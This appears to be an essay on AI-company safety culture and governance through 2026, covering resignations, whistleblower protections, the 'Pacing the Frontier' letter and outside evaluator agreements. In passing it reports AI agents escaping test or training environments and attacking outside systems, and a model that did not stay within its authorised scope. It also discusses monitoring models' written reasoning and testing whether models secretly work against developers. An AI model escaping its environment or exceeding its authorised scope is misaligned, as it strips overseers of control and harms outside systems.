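Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements and started a company with its own written promises, which is more than most people who resign achieve. But their departure did not hold OpenAI to its promises, and it gave OpenAI another strong competitor, which made it harder to be careful. It also gave later critics another place to work, and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024.

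Leike resigned that May, in the same week as Ilya Sutskever. In public posts he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He wanted more effort to go into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models, and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team was also short of the computing power OpenAI had promised. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, even if this delayed releases.

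Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed Leike among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them. One of the eight, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Four of the eight, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed the staff letter of November 2023. Only about 25 employees hadn't signed it, so roughly a sixth of the non-signers had left within six months. The numbers are small, but they fit Hirschman's argument.

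The resignations may still have had some effect. Less than two weeks after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee. Altman initially sat on it, and it became independent of management only that September. OpenAI didn't say that it was responding to Leike. If it was, his departure helped produce the veto that California later wrote into its agreement with the company. That would be a rare case of staff pressure creating a governance structure.

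### Paying for silence

Kokotajlo's resignation also exposed the terms on which people left OpenAI. The company had asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that he refused, that OpenAI backed down when the press reported it, and that the law offered him little protection. All three campaign for whistleblower laws, but OpenAI didn't dispute that the terms existed. Altman said he hadn't known about them and was embarrassed, and the company released former employees from the agreements. In July 2024, Anthropic conceded that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

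These terms also distort the evidence about culture. If former employees could have lost a lot of money by criticising OpenAI, their silence before May 2024 is not a sign that they were satisfied.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws cover reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Their requests to the companies included an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts.

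Employees also need someone inside the company who will act on a warning. According to a letter from members of Congress, described in The Next Web's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026), two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, since the letter relies on The New York Times. If it is accurate, the staff did what a good safety culture requires, but it made no difference because nobody with authority over the schedule agreed.

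### Breaking up the safety teams

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in 2024, it said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. It also dissolved Rosie Campbell's AGI preparation team. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

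An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) originally repeated the Financial Times account, but now includes OpenAI's denial and an admission that the outlet should have asked for comment before publishing. Both sides accept that OpenAI assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

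OpenAI may have had sensible reasons, since a biologist who sits beside the people training a model might catch problems sooner than a separate team would. But a team with its own leader can refuse to approve something, and its members can resign together, as the Superalignment team's two leaders did. Specialists spread across other groups report to different managers and may not know that their colleagues share their worries.

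In October 2026 David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic. He knew the company's written promises well. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and supervised the safety reports for 12 major launches.

Leike had complained mainly about resources and priorities, whereas Robinson objected to OpenAI's whole method. He argued that iterative deployment, which Altman traces to lessons from GPT-2, finds problems after they occur and so more or less guarantees that some will. He thought this unacceptable once a single failure might be irreversible, and wanted AI companies to learn from fields like aviation and nuclear engineering, which build in several layers of protection. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial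 minds'* quotes OpenAI's response that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down."

Robinson's choice shows why leaving is so tempting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but believed the pace inside made this nearly impossible. His essay reached far more people than an internal memo would have, but his departure left OpenAI without the main author of its framework just when the company had promised to revise it.

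### Three dismissals in October 2026

Early in October OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

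Korbak and Balesni were also trying to preserve a safety technique. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Newer designs might reason more powerfully while writing down less. During the summer, Balesni promoted a proposal for all the companies to agree to avoid such designs. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive at OpenAI. He also says he got permission to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and shared a version with him that left out company secrets.

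On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI started looking for the source. Its investigators asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

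OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, published in full by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, encouraged critical debate, and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. They declined to give details because OpenAI keeps individual employment matters private. A spokeswoman added that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

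The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and say nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak says the only reason he heard, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI later said the access wasn't the problem but didn't say what was. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking the Astra story, which they say undermined their efforts to get companies to cooperate. Greenblatt denies leaking it too.

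Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide. OpenAI may have evidence it can't show without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, and any company is entitled to dismiss people who pass on its model designs. But outsiders can't easily assess the claim of "clear policies" without seeing the policies, and the researchers say that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the METR investigation while they worked on it. Investigators also questioned other employees. The researchers' account would be more credible if some of those employees had used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, and OpenAI's would be more credible if it had dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar conduct.

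Safety researchers are probably more exposed to this kind of dismissal, whatever the managers' motives. They often need to compare notes with people outside the company, and the most useful facts about a model's safety can also be the most commercially valuable. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, also excludes information about model designs. A secrecy rule that applies to everyone will catch safety staff more often than engineers who never need to talk to outsiders. In April 2024 OpenAI fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

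In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to avoid further changes that make models harder to monitor, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts under clear rules. OpenAI said it agreed with the first two recommendations, and in November it announced four assessors, including METR. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but so far it hasn't. They had also feared that it would narrow METR's access, which is harder for outsiders to see.

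Their warning about fear among the remaining staff doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were fair. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing its rules for contact with outside safety groups. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal.

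### A thousand signatures

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might soon speed up progress beyond anyone's control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing development. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to the letter that she, Korbak and Balesni wrote after their dismissal.

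The signatories were spread very unevenly across the companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reproduces a count by the researcher Andrew Trask from the first evening, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

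LinkedIn probably exaggerates OpenAI's size. A March 2026 estimate of about 4,500 employees would put the share who signed nearer 8%. The number of OpenAI signatories later rose to 394. Meta's chief scientist also signed, but xAI was absent.

Anthropic's lead may reflect its culture, since people who worry about AI tend to apply there and some of OpenAI's critics have moved there. Signing was also easier at Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other founders had signed. Altman was not among the leading signatories, although OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter that week, while Google said more generally that it was committed to developing AI safely.

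An employee who signs a letter that the employer endorses runs little risk, so the number of signatures is better evidence of what staff believe than of what they would do to enforce a promise. The Maven protesters asked Google to give up a contract, whereas the signatories of 2026 asked the government for help. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) stresses that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had used much the same argument in February to justify withdrawing its promise to pause. Staff who accept that argument are unlikely to revolt when their employer drops a promise that its rivals never made.

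The letter may have been more useful in giving company leaders a politically acceptable word. In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about human extinction, Amodei called for the industry to pace its work, and Altman agreed. Both companies promised to admit outside assessors, and OpenAI had begun to do so by November. The government has moved more slowly. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors of the House's main bill on the most capable AI models, was still redrafting it at the start of December.

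### California's protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks, and it protects some of the employees who might notice a company breaking them. The protection applies to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An AI developer may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

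The first ground lets an employee report a danger even if the company is breaking no law, which addresses the gap that "A Right to Warn" criticized. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. Directors should therefore hear from staff even if the chief executive tells them nothing. OpenAI's independent directors had no such channel in 2023, when they learned about their company from screenshots.

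SB 53 protects reports to a fairly narrow group of recipients, including the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists, the general public or outside assessors such as METR. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, so this law would not have been enough for him. It probably doesn't cover Balesni's and Korbak's conversations with outside researchers either.

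Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned internally for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. If he brought a claim, he would have to show that he had reported a danger covered by the law and that the report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that keeps employment matters private would therefore have to show its reasons to a judge instead of simply asserting that they were good.

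The main difficulty is often proving why someone lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost hers in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, yet those colleagues have to decide whether to raise concerns of their own.

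A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by also covering former employees and contractors and protecting reports about security vulnerabilities. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress could also weaken California's laws. The first version of Trahan's bill would have replaced the state's frontier safety laws with federal rules, while her newer draft would override only weaker state laws. It isn't clear that either version would affect California's whistleblower protections.

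The law mainly reduces the risk employees take by speaking up, and it can't make them do so. That protection matters most where colleagues already see reporting problems as part of the job.

### What a staff survey would have to measure

Almost all the public evidence about safety culture at AI companies comes from people who resigned, lost their jobs or testified in a lawsuit. No leading AI company appears to have published a survey of how its staff see its safety culture. The closest substitutes are letters, which show how many people were willing to sign, and safety frameworks, which describe the culture that managers want outsiders to see.

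A useful staff survey would ask about events more than attitudes, since nearly everyone will agree that safety matters. It could ask whether employees had seen a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it, what happened next, and whether they would report it again. It should also ask what they think would happen if a test failed the week before a launch. An outside organisation would have to run the survey anonymously and publish safety staff's answers separately from product teams'. Comparing answers by size of shareholding would test whether equity makes people less willing to object.

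The survey would also need to include people who have left. If 30 of a company's 100 employees distrust its handling of safety and 15 of them resign, the share who distrust it falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85), even though nobody has changed their mind and the company is no safer. A company that surveyed only its current staff could mistake the departure of its critics for an improvement in its culture.

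## How much depends on what the leaders believe?

Employees can object to a broken promise or resign over it, but the chief executive usually makes the final decision. In several of the most expensive choices of 2026, no guardian was visibly forcing the chief executive to decide as they did. Leaders' beliefs therefore matter a great deal, but they protect a promise less well when somebody above the leader has the last word, and a leader who keeps one promise may drop another in the same week.

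### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. As a condition of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, and Hassabis later said that the terms ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2019 the Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the two companies had also signed an agreement giving the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

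On paper, this agreement went further than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has promised, because Google would have lost control of its most valuable product. But Google and DeepMind never published it or named the board's members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board was doing anything.

DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for a separate legal status. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021. Under the new arrangement, a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

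Google had a reasonable case for refusing to give up control. It was covering DeepMind's losses, which ran to hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 it forgave a debt of about £1.1 billion. The founders had already sold the company, so they could offer little in return except their willingness to stay.

After that they had to rely on their own standing inside Google. Suleyman left in 2022. Hassabis stayed, and in April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and put him in charge of both. This gave him influence over all of Google's most capable models, which he wouldn't have had as head of an independent DeepMind. But he still answered to Sundar Pichai, and in February 2025 he co-signed the post introducing Google's new AI principles, which dropped the old ban on weapons, even though he had made a ban on military use a condition of the sale eleven years earlier.

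Hassabis may have changed his mind, as the post's argument about democracies suggests, or he may have gone along with a decision that Pichai would have made anyway. Either way, the promise lapsed while the person who had asked for it still ran DeepMind, so keeping the same leader does not guarantee that a promise will last.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic's chief executive had more freedom to act on his beliefs, and he did so in February 2026. The US Department of Defense had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, arguing that the law already regulated surveillance and weapons and that a supplier should not decide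 what the military may do.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to agree. Officials threatened to use a Cold War law to compel the company, or to label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Amodei published his refusal on the 26th. He thought current models were too unreliable to fire weapons without a human and offered to help the department improve them, but he didn't reject autonomous weapons in principle. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle.

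The government then carried out its threat. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department applied the supply chain label, which also gave its contractors a reason to drop Claude. Anthropic's executives estimated in court filings that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026, though they had an incentive to estimate high. The dispute also attracted customers, since Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend.

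Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the ban and the label later that month, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law, so the department could keep Anthropic out of its contracts while that case continued. By 29 September relations with the White House had improved enough for Anthropic to join its rivals in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits.

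Amodei's beliefs probably explain the refusal best, because he had set out his reasons before the deadline existed. In a January essay he had called mass domestic surveillance with AI illegitimate even for a democracy, and had urged great caution about fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's governance structure contributed less, since the trust did not yet have its majority on the board and has no power over individual contracts. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allowed its directors either to turn down the money or to take it. Reuters reported in early March that some investors were pressing for a truce. The share structure may have helped Amodei resist them.

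Staff influence is harder to rule out. Anthropic attracts people who worry about these uses of AI, and Amodei may have expected some of them to leave if he gave in. In that case they would have influenced him without doing anything outsiders could see. Internal messages from that week could show whether he or his colleagues discussed the risk of resignations.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it dealt with the same customer that week and had a guardian with stronger legal powers. The New Yorker's *The Political Scene* describes how Sam Altman publicly backed Anthropic's position and then, within days, made a deal for OpenAI to replace Anthropic. Altman disputes that he abandoned the position, saying OpenAI's contract contained the same limits. He had the contract amended after critics complained that its wording on domestic surveillance was too weak, and he conceded that the rushed deal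 had looked opportunistic. The wording OpenAI published relies heavily on existing laws and policies, which a government can change. The comparison suggests that the chief executive mattered more than the structure, but it covers only two companies.

But Amodei's beliefs didn't protect every promise. On the day he met Hegseth, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, arguing that less careful developers would carry on anyway. The same argument applied to the Pentagon, since it found another supplier within hours of the deadline, but Amodei did not accept it there.

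Amodei may have thought it worse to take part in mass surveillance than to keep building models that others would build anyway. The stakes for the company also differed. The contract was small beside Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year that month. The supply chain label made refusing much riskier than losing the contract alone, but a long pause could have lost the company its place among the leaders. Even a leader who believes in a commitment may abandon it if keeping it would hurt the company enough, and it would take more decisions like these to find out how much harm Amodei would accept.

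### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents from several companies got out of their test or training environments and reached or attacked outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in response.

- On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.
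- On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Both companies announced these decisions without saying who made them. Management can stop its own training without anyone's permission. OpenAI also had a written rule, the Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra as critical on 1 September. By then Anthropic had no comparable rule, because it had withdrawn its pledge to pause six months earlier, but it still stopped some of its work.

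This is fairly good evidence that leaders act on the concerns they express. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the Astra delay "a good decision" in an interview in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But both companies stopped after something had gone wrong in their own systems, when continuing could have led to another break-in and more lawsuits. OpenAI also had a safety committee that could have blocked the release. A chief executive who cared only about money might well have paused too. It would be stronger evidence of belief if a company had stopped because of a danger its models had not yet shown.

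The cost of the pauses is also unclear. OpenAI later said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Nobody outside the company has measured that cost. OpenAI could help by publishing how long the pause lasted and how much computing power stood idle.

Meanwhile the companies kept releasing other models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei published his call to slow down. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that pointed out this inconsistency at both companies. The inconsistency falls short of hypocrisy, because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and said it did not mean halting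 training. But almost any release schedule could satisfy that definition if the company alone decides how much time is enough.

Altman also wanted to replace the older promises. In a post described in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he argued that policies such as the Preparedness Framework had focused on releasing finished models, while the danger now also arose during development. The Hugging Face attack had shown that this gap was real. OpenAI had begun writing a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. But a threshold written in advance has the advantage that outsiders can compare it with what the company later did, whereas they can judge a safety case only if the company shows it to them.

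### The pledges on embedded evaluators

Amodei made one promise in September that outsiders could check fairly soon. He committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. He wanted other companies to give evaluators the same access, and governments to require it.

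His reason was that promises to slow down are worth little if nobody can verify them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman replied on X that employee-like access for independent evaluators was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too.

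Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, adds that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, and OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later.

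| | Anthropic with METR, October | OpenAI with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as the internal risk teams | Selected models, data and records, depending on the project |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
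| Talking to staff | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague | Only some assessors seem able to, and Apollo mainly with pre-approved staff |
| Checking the company's own commitments | METR can publish on incidents and company practices | None of the four projects covers this |
| Publishing | No veto; METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

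Anthropic's agreement comes close to what Amodei promised. The main exception is model architecture, which affects how easily anyone can monitor a model's reasoning. METR may also be unable to examine everything it has access to. It has six people inside, or about one for every 900 Anthropic employees on LinkedIn. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compares this unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Krell sells security services and has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the staffing ratio supports his view.

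Anthropic also gives its other evaluators much less access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers, with only METR in the highest. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI's agreements are further from what Altman said. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader scope. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

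The restrictions on staff conversations may matter most. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee with a serious worry would probably hesitate to share it on those terms. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

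Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Mikita Balesni, another of the three, had watched outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Given Altman's promise, he recalls asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Both men have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main complaint.

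OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some plans support the expectation of deeper relationships. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR are also discussing a broader study of the company's monitoring. Altman set no deadline, so he could still keep his promise in full.

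The change in language is harder to defend. In September Altman endorsed "employee-like access", but in November OpenAI promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The programme plausibly satisfies that weaker promise. thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge and sees this as a sign that the company is retreating from it. He still thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing capable assessors without being forced to act.

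The companies' different outcomes may reflect their circumstances as well as whether Amodei and Altman believed in the idea. Amodei chose the wording himself and presumably knew roughly what Anthropic could deliver, while Altman publicly agreed to a rival's proposal. OpenAI was also investigating a leak and facing a lawsuit from California, which gave its lawyers reasons to restrict conversations. Anthropic started from a position similar to OpenAI's on publication. Part of the credit for the better agreement may belong to METR, which set out its conditions in public and could have refused to take part.

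### Can one leader pull the others along?

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a theory of how one company's good behaviour can spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

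If this works, a leader's beliefs can influence companies that the leader doesn't run. The evaluator pledges fit the theory quite well, since Altman publicly matched Amodei's promise, and Toner notes that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) made a similar one. But the pledges also show the theory's main weakness, that a rival can copy the announcement more easily than the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to count, and this speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

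Amodei accepts that there is a tension, but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy because the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. The events of February fit his description.

### Altman's own answer about trust

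In June 2023 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Altman why people should trust him. He said they shouldn't, that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, but he was back within days. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi recalls his 2023 answer while discussing The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, published in April 2026. The magazine's writers found no conclusive proof of wrongdoing, but thought the persistent allegations about his conduct showed the danger of giving him so much power.

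On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman offered commitments of a different kind in an essay, "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed limiting how far AI systems can exceed human intelligence, and relaxing the limits as safety techniques improve. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same.

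Like the stop-and-assist clause, this promise requires OpenAI to give up its main goal in circumstances that OpenAI itself would have to recognise. The essay, as the press describes it, doesn't name an outside judge. The plan to measure progress is more concrete. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and will publish its own figures over time even though rivals could learn from them. thezvi considers the first release of this data an excellent sign. Publishing commercially sensitive data is a small sacrifice that outsiders can verify, so it is better evidence than the promise never to build a dangerous system.

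Amodei makes a similar claim about Anthropic. He believes safe AI is possible, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He probably means it. But the promise depends entirely on his and his colleagues' judgement, and people who have staked their careers and a $2 trillion company on safe AI being possible are badly placed to notice if they are wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects on similar grounds to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares.

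### The case for outside enforcement

Toner and Tasha McCauley, the other director who lost her seat after the 2023 crisis, made the best-known case against relying on leaders in a May 2024 article for The Economist. They wrote that, based on their experience, "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and concluded that governments had to start building effective regulation. They also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect large ones.

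Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement, replied in the same magazine. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal, and said that OpenAI also supported effective regulation. The finding weakens the claim that the old board lost because of profit incentives, but it doesn't refute the wider argument, because a board that can't get accurate information from its chief executive can't govern the company, whatever his motives.

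In November 2026, Toner said she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again. She added that if hopes for the future depend on a single person being trustworthy, "we're in pretty bad shape", in a rough translation from Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). That argument applies to Amodei as much as to Altman. Toner wants better structures and more people with more points of view involved in the decisions.

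In January 2026, eight months before the chief executives' pledges, SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* quoted Toner calling on companies to disclose their risks and decisions and to let in independent auditors. In September she told NPR that voluntary auditors are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She thinks the government should at least certify them and the law should protect their access to information. OpenAI's agreements two months later supported her concern, since the assessors got only the access the company was willing to give.

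Altman says he welcomes federal safety requirements but that companies shouldn't wait for them. He says OpenAI doesn't need a new law or an exemption from competition law to start earning the public's confidence. Amodei likewise argues that because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, agrees that developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down and sharing evidence about risk. But he also thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level will require domestic and international coordination.

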